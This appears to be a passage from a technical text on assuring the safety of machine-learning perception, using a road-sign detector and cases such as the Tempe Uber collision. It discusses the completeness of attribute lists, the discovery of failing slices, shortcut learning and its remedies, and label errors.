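The main advantage of a hazard list is that it helps a team decide which gaps to fill first. An attribute grid gives a half-hidden wildlife warning sign in fog the same weight as a half-hidden stop sign in fog, whereas a hazard list lets the team spend more of its budget on the stop sign.

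The order still depends on how the team rates each hazard. ISO 26262 bases this rating on the severity of the injury, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. Abbaspour and colleagues rate the hands-off hazard as severe but infrequent and normally controllable, which places it below the lowest safety level. But ISO 21448 requires further assessment of the remaining risk, because severity and controllability are both rated above zero. A team that ranked its data needs by the ISO 26262 level alone might collect data on the motorway-like roads last.

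Analysts also face a deeper limit on what they can list, because they think in terms of signs, fog and glare, while a neural network may rely on patterns they have no name for. HAZOP works well for a chemical plant because engineers designed the valve and know what flow through it means, but nobody designed the part of a neural network that recognises a stop sign. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) points out that even a "pedestrian" is an emergent phenomenon in an image represented as pixel values, and one can't easily deduce it from the pixels.

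A detector might miss a clean stop sign in good light because of the brickwork behind it. Analysts using guide words are unlikely to think of this, since the picture would not look difficult to a person. CV-HAZOP includes the algorithm as one of its locations, but its analysts had to consider a generic algorithm and could not examine what a particular network had learned. The road-sign team's reliance on conditions that trouble human drivers has the same weakness. The conditions that troubled earlier autonomous systems are probably a better guide, although a new network may fail under different conditions.

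Engineers can find some of these failures by testing the trained model and studying its mistakes. They could then add brickwork to the list, collect suitable pictures and retrain the detector. But retraining changes how the network represents everything else, so it may introduce a new weakness while removing the old one. The team therefore has to repeat the search with each new version.

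## Whether a list can vouch for its own completeness

The six features in the road-sign example don't include dirt on the camera lens. Machine Learning Requirement 2 therefore doesn't cover the detector's performance with a dirty lens, Data Requirement 5 doesn't require pictures taken through one, and a tester who works through the six features won't try one. The detector could meet every stated requirement and still start missing stop signs when salt from winter roads builds up on its lens.

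A critic can turn this example into a general charge of circularity:

1. A team judges whether its data are complete by comparing them with a list.
2. Engineers write the list from what they already know.
3. The team uses the same list to write the requirements, collect the training data and design the tests.
4. An attribute missing from the list is therefore missing from all three, and nothing in the process can reveal the omission.

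"Circular" isn't quite the right word, because a circular argument assumes its own conclusion. A team that claims to have covered every item on its list has assumed nothing of the kind. It counted the samples, and the count could have come out badly. The trouble starts when someone takes the count as support for the larger claim that the data cover everything that matters. Let $M$ be the possibility that the list omits an important attribute. Since the count concerns only listed items,

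$$P(\text{pass} \mid M) = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } M),$$

and by Bayes' rule a pass leaves the probability of $M$ where it was. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of an important omission should still think so afterwards. (A pass might be faint evidence that the team is careful in general.) As a check for omissions, then, the count is a test that cannot fail.

The list is also a shared source of error for the requirements, the training data and the tests. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one in ten chance that the training data lack some important condition, and the same chance that the tests lack it. Both would lack it one time in a hundred if the omissions were independent, but one time in ten if both came from the same gap in the list. Agreement between the requirements, the data and the tests is therefore much weaker evidence of completeness than it looks.

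### Where the charge holds

It is hard to judge whether a dataset is complete without comparing it with a list. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) defines completeness as the extent to which a dataset covers the scenarios relevant to the stated safety goals. The team has to identify those scenarios and then apply a coverage metric, which can't make up for a scenario that nobody identified. A random sample from the conditions of use doesn't require a list, but it contains very few rare cases.

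The charge of circularity fails when engineers understand a component well enough to know the list is complete, as they sometimes do. VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system described earlier, receives only five quantities. None of them carries information about the colour of the other aircraft, so colour can't affect the system's advice. Other things may still affect safety, such as how quickly the pilot follows the advice. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes an earlier safety argument for a simple learned function, which was convincing because the relevant properties of the environment and the model could be determined with high certainty.

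It is much stronger against a camera on an open road, where anything that reflects or blocks light can change the input. The same paper uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. It attributes the gap to an unpredictable environment, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people who understand the context to a machine that doesn't. An engineer might intend the car to watch for people anywhere in the road but specify only people at crossings. A network may also rely on features that nobody intended it to learn, and these are unlikely to be on anyone's list.

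In medicine, the list often includes only what the hospital happened to record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that researchers usually look for systematic failures by dividing the validation images according to recorded attributes, so they miss failures that depend on characteristics of the image signal that clinical records leave out. A radiologist might strongly suspect that a scanner setting matters but be unable to count images by that setting because the hospital didn't record it.

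The last step of the charge goes too far, because an attribute missing from the list can still appear in the images. Some of the German road images may well come from cars with dirty lenses. Suppose the team has 10,400 test images, each with one stop sign, and 104 of them show a smeared view. If the detector misses half of the smeared signs and 4% of the others, it misses about 464 signs, or 4.5%, which is within the 5% limit. The failure is in the data, but the average hides it, and nobody has a reason to look at the smeared images separately.

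### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

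The software predicted where an object would go partly from a typical goal for that kind of object, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. It gave pedestrians away from a crossing no explicit goal, so it could predict that they would cross only from their observed movement, and only while it continued to classify them as pedestrians. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and, by design, delayed braking for one second.

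Uber trained its vehicle operators to watch for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they routinely met them during automated driving. By then, the fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

The collision therefore shows that an item can be missing from the list behind a design even though people elsewhere in the company know about it and encounter it at work. Long experience on the road did not correct the omission. But Tempe is not a clear example of the circularity charge, because Uber did not use one list for everything. The operators' training covered jaywalking, and the road tests repeatedly included the condition that the designers had left out. The collision also does not show that the training images lacked jaywalkers, since the omission that NTSB describes was in path prediction.

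The omission was also only one of several causes. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber added crossing outside a crosswalk to the software's list of possible pedestrian goals and made the software keep each object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The simulation included several changes at once, so it doesn't show how much the added goal contributed.

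### Published taxonomies and field reports

The easiest way to find omissions is to compare the list with somebody else's. ISO 34503, the 2023 standard for describing operational design domains, groups conditions under scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. It includes snowfall, which is not among Hawkins's six features, so a team could find that gap in minutes. The CV-HAZOP catalogue would add problems with the lens to the list.

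Taxonomies are less helpful with behaviour. Uber's restrictions on testing in Tempe concerned speed, type of road, weather and road surface. A team could have compared all of these with a taxonomy of conditions without asking where pedestrians cross. Manufacturers that start from the same popular taxonomy can also all leave out whatever it omits.

Accident records can add items that nobody thought of, but only after the harm has occurred, and they cover only the accidents that have happened so far. Uber's records for the 18 months before the Tempe collision contain 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33, another vehicle hit the test vehicle, usually from behind. In two, the test vehicle hit a bollard or a parked car, and in the other two, a passer-by vandalised a stationary vehicle. An engineer could have studied all these records and still not added jaywalkers to the list.

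The operators' everyday experience was a better source. They could mark unusual events on a tablet in the vehicle, and they had seen jaywalkers many times without a collision. Such reports help only if they reach the people who write the list and those people act on them. (What share of situations remains unseen after a given amount of driving is a separate, statistical question.)

### Two teams and an estimate of what both missed

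A second team that writes its own list can catch some of the first team's omissions. The overlap between the lists also gives an estimate of how many items both teams missed, by the same capture-recapture method that SMIRK's reviewers used for faults in a document.

In an invented example, one team lists 40 attributes and another lists 30, with 24 on both lists. The estimated total is the product of the two lengths divided by the overlap:

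$$\hat{N} = \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50.$$

Together the teams have listed $40 + 30 - 24 = 46$ attributes, which leaves 4 unlisted.

This is probably an underestimate. Suppose there are 50 attributes that automotive engineers tend to think of, and the teams independently find 80% and 60% of them. On average they will list 40 and 30, with $0.8 \times 0.6 \times 50 = 24$ in common. Suppose there are another 30 attributes that neither team would think of, because their members took similar courses and have always driven in the same climate. The lists and the estimate stay the same, but 34 attributes are now unlisted instead of 4.

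Less extreme blind spots have a similar effect. Let $p_a$ be the probability that a team lists attribute $a$, and suppose it is the same for both teams. The expected length of each list is $\sum p_a$ and the expected overlap is $\sum p_a^2$, so the estimate will be close to

$$\frac{\left(\sum p_a\right)^2}{\sum p_a^2} \le N,$$

where $N$ is the true number of attributes. The two sides are equal only if every attribute is equally easy to think of. If 50 of 100 attributes have a probability of 0.9 and the other 50 have a probability of 0.1, the estimate is about 61. The teams would expect to have missed about two attributes when they had really missed about 41.

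The estimate also depends on how people match the lists. One team may write "rain" where the other writes "drops on the lens". If a reviewer decides that four of the 24 matches are really different attributes, the estimated total rises to 60 and the number of unlisted attributes to 10. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* quotes a principle from the economist Sheila Dow that a probability is measurable only when people know the range of possible outcomes. Nobody knows the full range of attributes, so the estimate is better used as a warning than as a figure in a risk calculation. A high estimate is a good reason for the teams to keep looking, but a low one is only weak evidence that the lists are complete.

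Teams with different backgrounds are more useful. Specialists in optics and specialists in traffic behaviour would list fewer of the same items, which would raise the estimate. It might then be too high, but for safety an overestimate is better than an underestimate.

The Tempe case gives some evidence that separate design is valuable. The test vehicle was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber deactivated that system during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but NTSB also cites a track test in which a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle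 or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### Searching for groups on which the model fails

A team can also look for patterns in the model's mistakes without first guessing the missing attribute. Researchers call this slice discovery, where a "slice" is a group of inputs with something in common. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two main approaches. In "slice-then-tag" methods, software represents each image as a set of numbers and groups failures whose numbers are similar, and a person or captioning model then describes each group. In "tag-then-slice" methods, a large model first labels the images with attributes, and software then looks for combinations of attributes with many errors.

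With luck, the road-sign detector's 52 misses through a dirty lens would form one group, and an engineer would notice the smears. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people recognise what such groups have in common. They showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs from two slice discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, and random selections of errors for comparison. The students had to describe where an object detection model performed badly. The researchers then checked each description on a new sample of photographs that matched it, and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on them was more than 20 percentage points below its average for that object.

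Of the 136 descriptions that could be checked, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors, and only Domino was significantly better than random errors. For three quarters of the groups from the two methods, the three students who saw the group did not all give the same explanation. Descriptions that fitted most of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. A team should therefore treat each description as a hypothesis and test it on new images before adding the attribute to its list.

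Newer methods score well at finding failures that researchers already know about. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size", and then predicts the answer from those concepts. It finds the concepts that most influence the wrong answers, groups the errors by the network's predictions for those concepts, and reports which concepts characterise each group. The scores below are for networks that learned both steps together. Each known failing group is matched to the discovered group that fits it best. The score is the share of that discovered group's ten most typical images that belong to the known group, averaged over the known groups.

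| Task | Known failing groups | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Sex of a person in a photograph | Men with blonde hair, women with heavy make-up | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Cats or dogs | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Sum of two digits | Pairs of 1s that are not red, pairs of 2s | 0.41 | 1.00 |

We can learn little about unlisted attributes from these scores, because the concepts that define the known failures were already on the list. Konforti and colleagues had added the background to the bird concepts and "red" to the digit concepts. They acknowledge that the method needs complete and faithful concept labels and may do worse without them. The method did find failures that nobody had defined in advance, such as a right-hand 3 that the network classified as a 2. But there was no known answer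 to compare these with, so Konforti and colleagues could judge them only qualitatively.

Even less of the evidence applies to the road-sign detector. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that most benchmarks for slice discovery involve classifying whole images and use simplified correlations. A sign detector has to find several objects in one frame, and it may miss a small sign while detecting the others correctly.

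Medical imaging gives more direct evidence about groups outside the records. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares groups defined by patient metadata with groups that an algorithm discovers, and reports that discovery can systematically expose performance gaps in synthetic and real settings. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that discovered groups may have no clear clinical meaning. In that case, a hospital would learn that its model fails on a group but not which patients to protect.

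Methods that group images by a network's internal representation may also miss some failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* notes that training encourages a network to ignore variations irrelevant to its task. If the representation contains little information about a scanner setting, grouping by it may not separate the images that setting affects.

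*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) recommends searching only along dimensions that safety experts have already defined, because developers can then collect more data for the weak groups. This is sensible for fixing known kinds of weakness, but it cannot add new kinds to the list. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) argues that people's cognitive biases limit the failures they find, and instead trains a second model to ask increasingly difficult questions about the images in a dataset. This search still depends on what the images show. If none were taken through a dirty lens, for example, neither people nor software can use them to find the failures a dirty lens causes in the detector.

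### Causal models of the environment

A different approach is to write down how conditions in the world produce the failure. In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) propose a formal model of the environment, the context and the system's internal state, which together define when the system can operate safely. The model combines causal relationships with probabilities and explicit constraints. They want it to help close the semantic gap, and they use examples from autonomous driving to illustrate how it can be used for hazard analysis and safety requirements.

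Predicting collisions is not enough for this purpose. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns that poor visibility is correlated with a higher risk of collision. A safety engineer needs to know how deteriorating visibility affects safety, which the correlation alone doesn't establish.

For the road-sign detector, an engineer could trace the light from the sign, through the air and the lens, to the sensor. At each stage, the engineer would ask what else could change the light, and the lens would be hard to overlook. This still relies on what the engineer knows. But a causal model also makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong, which a coverage count does not. Suppose the team believes that the time of year affects the detector only through its six listed features. Then, writing $z$ for the values of those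 features,

$$P(\text{miss} \mid z, \text{month}) = P(\text{miss} \mid z).$$

If the detector misses 3% of signs in July and 6% in January with the same recorded values of all six features, and the difference is too large to be chance, the team's model is wrong. Road salt on the lens could explain the difference, or the levels may be too broad, so that "low rain" in January is heavier than "low rain" in July. Either way, the team knows that its list needs revising before anyone has identified what is wrong with it. The comparison requires dated images, including some taken through dirty lenses. If the recording cars always set out with freshly cleaned cameras, the miss rates could be the same in both months.

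## Shortcut learning in data that cover every attribute

A detector can learn the wrong rule even from a dataset with no gaps. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training images, so the network can come to rely on any feature that helps predict the label, even one unrelated to the task. If most of the stop signs in a dataset stand in front of brick walls, a brick wall becomes evidence of a stop sign. An association like this, which holds in the data but not in general, is called a spurious correlation, and a decision rule that relies on one is called a shortcut.

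*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the mechanism with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use location instead of shape, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere.

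Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels all fit those training pictures. The pixel count works because the moons were smaller. All three rules also pass a test drawn from the same distribution, so such a test can't distinguish them. The road-sign team's internal test has this limitation because it uses a fifth of the same image collection.

The rule a network learns depends partly on how easy each feature is to extract. A brick wall across half the frame is probably easier to extract than the outline of a sign 16 pixels wide. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that deep networks do not use the available features in the statistically best way, and that the size and colour of a background affect how readily they rely on it. A stronger correlation also makes a shortcut easier to learn, according to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026).

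### A full grid and a brick wall

Suppose the road-sign team has filled each of the 1,728 cells in its grid with 20 stop signs and 20 no-entry signs. The background is not on the team's list of attributes. In every cell, 19 of the 20 stop signs stand in front of a brick wall, but only one of the 20 no-entry signs does.

Suppose also that a network can read the sign itself in 80% of the pictures, and that the rest are too dark or blurred. If it guesses between the two signs in those hard pictures, its accuracy is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 90\%$. If it uses the wall instead, its accuracy is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 99\%$. Using the wall cuts the error from 10% to 1%, so training favours it.

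| Where the team tests the network | Stop signs identified |
|---|---|
| Streets like those in the training data (walls behind 95% of stop signs) | 99% |
| Streets with walls behind half of the stop signs | 90% |
| Streets with no walls behind stop signs | 80% |

Checking the accuracy of each cell separately would not help much, because even in a cell where every picture is hard, relying on the wall gives the right answer 95% of the time. All the stop signs that the network misses in the first test lack a wall. Signs without a wall make up only 5% of the stop signs, so the misses amount to 1% of the total.

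A coverage check could reveal the problem if the team listed the background as an attribute. Each cell would then split in two, and the half for stop signs without a wall would hold a single picture. The dataset would fail a check that required five pictures per cell but pass a check that required one.

Because the background is not a listed attribute, counting the examples for each attribute does not reveal the problem. But an engineer who thought to examine the stop signs without walls separately would find the failure, as with the smeared signs described earlier.

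The problem is harder to find when an unlisted feature accompanies the label in every available source. For example, every stop sign in every dataset might have a white line painted on the road beneath it. No existing image would show whether the detector needs the line, and the detector would also do well on data collected by others. It might then fail at a newly resurfaced junction where the line has not been repainted.

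### The early experiments

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured what happens when a feature is listed as an attribute but unbalanced in the data. They built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that most water birds appeared over water and most land birds over land. All four combinations of bird and background appeared in the 4,795 training images, but only 56 images showed a water bird over land. They also predicted hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men.

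Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\min_{g} P(h(x) = y \mid g),$$

where $g$ is a combination of label and background, or of hair colour and sex. They compared standard training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the error of the worst group instead of the average error.

| Training method | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
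|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

With standard training, the networks classified almost every training image correctly, including those in the rarest group. They had enough capacity to memorise the exceptions while using the background to classify the rest. For the same reason, group DRO helped little on CelebA until Sagawa and colleagues made memorising harder with a strong penalty or early stopping. Group DRO also needs a group label for every training image, so it can't correct for a background that nobody has recorded.

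In medical imaging, the source of an image can reveal the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained COVID-19 detectors in a way that was common at the time. All 112,120 negative chest X-rays came from one American hospital, and all 408 positive ones came from scientific publications and websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore perfectly predicted the diagnosis in these data.

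The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Simpler models had the same gap. The gap also persisted when DeGrave and colleagues counted an external image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

They then edited individual images to find out what the models were using. X-rays carry a small marker that distinguishes left from right, and its style differed between the two sources. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

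Testing at a new hospital did not expose every shortcut. The position of the patient's shoulders also differed between positive and negative images in the first pair of sources, and the same difference appeared in the Spanish ones. Some of the model's remaining performance on the external test may therefore have been unrelated to the lungs.

In the road-sign and X-ray examples, the shortcut improves the training score, so any well-trained network is likely to learn it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies a different problem, in which many rules reach nearly the same score and which one the network learns depends on chance. The paper calls such a training process "underspecified".

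Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

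Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training. Two of the copies gave probabilities that matched the true frequencies of disease about equally well for familiar cameras, but they behaved quite differently on the new one. A hospital choosing between these two could not have told from their standard test results which was safer for its own camera.

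The building formula given earlier uses $\alpha$, the tolerable risk of a bad model, to allow for chance in training. If the safety requirements include performance on an unfamiliar camera, a team can't judge that risk from ordinary test scores.

### What recent models still rely on

The best controlled evidence on road signs is fairly reassuring. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) generated six synthetic datasets with 82 classes of German sign. In three of them, each sign appeared in its most likely surroundings, such as the countryside for wildlife warnings and towns for warnings about children. The other three used random surroundings.

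One network trained on frontal views with realistic surroundings correctly classified 99.88% of similar test images, and 99.80% when the surroundings were random. On 49,200 test images, that is about 98 errors instead of 59. The relative increase is large, but the detector would still be very accurate.

The effect was probably small because the signs were easy to read. In the brick-wall example, the background mattered only in the 20% of pictures where the network couldn't read the sign, and this test set had few such pictures. It included no rain, snow or fog, which Sielemann and colleagues want to add in future work. A countryside background also leaves dozens of possible classes, whereas the brick wall nearly determined the class.

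Teams can also create shortcuts while repairing gaps in their data. *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that replaces signs in real photographs with signs of rarer classes. A new sign can appear only where another sign already stood, so merge signs may appear far from any slip road and be paired in the data with the wrong kind of place. Hawkins's team faces a similar risk with its synthetic rain. If the generator leaves a faint texture in its images and the team uses the generator mainly for stop signs, the texture will predict a stop sign.

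The evidence is more worrying for end-to-end driving systems, in which one network turns sensor data into a planned path. Such a network can do well on some benchmarks by continuing the car's current motion. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes this as driving "by inertia" and warns of catastrophic failures when past motion is a poor guide. According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), a planner called AD-MLP, which uses the car's own motion and no camera images, succeeded on the nuScenes dataset but failed on Bench2Drive, where straight driving is less common. The nuScenes score would therefore have been poor evidence in a safety case that the planner could perceive the road.

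*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) argues that the improvements from vision-language models in driving could come from causal reasoning or from shortcuts in the language, and that standard driving metrics can't distinguish between the two.

Broad pre-training reduces some shortcuts, but the benefit depends on what the images show. In one test in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), two large pre-trained models, SAM3 and CLIP, were used without further training and did worse than a network trained in the ordinary way. In another test, on four dog breeds against varied backgrounds, several pre-trained models did about as well as methods designed for the task. The paper attributes this partly to the large number of dog pictures in the pre-training data. Pre-training may help less with half-hidden British road signs in fog, because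 pictures of them are much rarer.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected GPT-4o's mistakes on questions about real images and kept 124 that came from distinct spurious correlations. Adding ten synthetic variants of each gave 1,364 questions. The best of 15 large vision-language models answered 37.1% correctly, and fine-tuning on examples of such correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the questions came from one model's errors, so the low score doesn't show how often shortcuts cause mistakes in ordinary use. The gain from fine-tuning does suggest that models can learn to avoid kinds of shortcut they haven't met in training.

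Medical models also still rely on the wrong parts of an image. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) covered the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays. Even then, every model trained on PadChest, a large Spanish dataset, did better than chance.

### How much the remedies help

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five remedies under conditions that a medical team might face. Most of their tests used only 800 training images and 200 validation images, with each rare group having eight training images and two validation images.

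One task was to diagnose cancer in tissue images from Camelyon17, where the shortcut was the hospital's characteristic colour cast. Before any correction, a network scored 99.0% on the validation images but only 9.2% on the worst group in a balanced test. Another task was to recognise growing follicles, where the shortcut was the follicle's size. That dataset was naturally unbalanced, and its smallest group had 93 training images.

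The table shows worst-group accuracy when the methods that need group labels had correct ones.

| Remedy | How it works | Camelyon17, two rare groups | Camelyon17, one rare group | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.2% | 42.1% | 48.1% |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 23.0% | 60.5% | 70.8% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high error | 53.9% | 75.6% | 66.7% |
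| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut feature from the network's internal representation | 62.6% | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to the shortcut feature | 68.7% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| CFKD | Adds generated images that change the shortcut feature but keep the label | 45.9% | 36.2% | 66.7% |

The remedies often help a great deal, but none was best on all three datasets, and even the model with the highest score in the table misclassified about a quarter of the images in its worst group. CFKD had the most consistent results across all nine datasets in the study, which included faces and simple shapes, but it lowered accuracy on the worst group in one of the medical tests. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers.

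Every remedy except CFKD needs group labels, so somebody must first identify the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain the labels with a tool that groups images by which regions influenced the network, but the tool gave no usable labels for four of the nine datasets. CFKD instead needs a teacher who can label the generated images correctly. The study used a network trained on balanced data as a stand-in for a human expert, and a team with biased data wouldn't have such a network.

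Choosing a remedy is difficult because rare groups have few examples, which is also why the problem arose. With two validation images in a rare group, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the team chooses by average accuracy instead, it may pick the wrong model. In *SpurCon* (2026), the uncorrected model had higher average accuracy on a set of skin images than the corrected one, but its accuracy on the worst group was zero.

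A remedy may also work only for the exceptions in the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the rare groups, for instance by altering the mix of bird species. On the original data, the PDE method had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method, but it lost about 34.7% after such a change. A road-sign team that corrected its detector with a few stop signs in front of hedges should therefore also test it with signs in front of shop windows.

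### The claim that fails and evidence to repair it

In the AMLAS data argument, G3.3 can be true even when the data contain a shortcut, because the data still satisfy every stated requirement. G3.2, the claim that those requirements are sufficient, is false in this case. If the verification images have the same spurious correlation, they are also insufficient, because a model that relies on the shortcut will pass verification.

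More pictures of the same kind won't make either claim valid, because even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts, as Geirhos and colleagues note. The team needs evidence of how the trained detector behaves when the correlation no longer holds, and D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test that can provide it.

A stratified test divides existing test images by some feature and reports the accuracy for each part. It would have exposed the brick wall only if the team had recorded backgrounds. A shifted test uses images from a different distribution, such as photos from towns and cameras not used in development. The team doesn't have to know what the shortcut is to use this test, but it would also miss a feature that accompanies stop signs everywhere.

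A contrastive test compares an image $x$ with an edited version $x'$ that should have the same label. The useful figure is how often the answer changes:

$$P(h(x') \ne h(x)).$$

If the team in the worked example replaced the brick wall behind each stop sign with a hedge, the network would classify 20% of the signs differently. A network that relied only on the signs would classify almost all of them the same way as before, so the test distinguishes the two networks even if both score 99% on the original images.

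The team can test for shortcuts without suspecting walls in particular. It can cut out each sign and paste it into many randomly chosen scenes, which breaks the link between the sign and anything outside its outline, including a painted line on the road. It can also paint over the sign and check that the detector no longer reports one. Neither test would reveal reliance on something within the outline, such as a sticker that is common on stop signs in one town.

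Editing an image can itself disturb a detector, so the team needs a control like the random patches in the X-ray study. If pasting a sign back into its own scene also changes many of the detector's outputs, the cut edges may be the cause.

Heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced an answer, are weaker evidence. In the road-sign experiments of Sielemann and colleagues, training with realistic surroundings reduced the share of influence that fell on the sign from about 66% to 63% for one network. But training a network only on triangular signs raised the share for those signs from 58% to 66%, probably because it no longer had to distinguish their outline from other shapes. A low share can therefore have causes other than reliance on the surroundings. Heatmaps still help in choosing which parts of the image to edit.

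Some reliance on context is legitimate. Wildlife warnings are more likely in rural surroundings, and the networks in that study benefited from the background when it was realistic. For stop signs, the team could limit this reliance by requiring the detector to find 95% of them in any surroundings within the operational design domain. The detector could then use the background to exceed 95%, but would have to reach 95% without relying on it.

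As with the search for new weaknesses, the team has to repeat these tests each time it retrains the detector, even if only the random seed has changed.

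## Label errors

When a team counts the images in a cell, it assumes that each image is labeled with the right type and position for every sign. It also assumes that the attribute tags that place the image in that cell, such as weather and light, are right. If either assumption is wrong, the cell can appear to have enough images when it doesn't.

Let $n_c$ be the number of images counted in cell $c$, $p_c$ the share of them that really belong there, and $q_c$ the share of those with a wrong label. The number of usable images among those counted is

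$$n_c \, p_c \, (1 - q_c).$$

With 20 images, 85% correct tags and 5% wrong labels, this is about 16, so the cell would fail a minimum of 20. (Other images that belong in the cell may be sitting elsewhere in the grid, but nobody knows which ones they are.)

Label errors affect data on rare conditions most. Suppose 200 of the 52,000 road-sign images show heavy rain. A tagging program correctly tags all 200 but also tags 1% of the rest, or 518 images, as heavy rain. The program is right about 99% of the images, but only 28% of those it tags as heavy rain actually show it.

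Wrong tags can also hide a model's weakness. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* tested a network that should recognise the subject of each celebrity portrait as a person. The tagging model, CLIP, put 7,393 portraits in the group of women wearing hats, but only 2,947 belonged there according to the dataset's own labels. The network's error rate was 38% in CLIP's group and 69% in the correctly labelled group, because the wrongly tagged portraits were easier.

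A team can correct for this if it knows how often the tags are right. In the simplest case, where every image without the tag really lacks the attribute,

$$e_{\text{true}} = \frac{e_{\text{tagged}} - (1-p)\, e_{\text{rest}}}{p},$$

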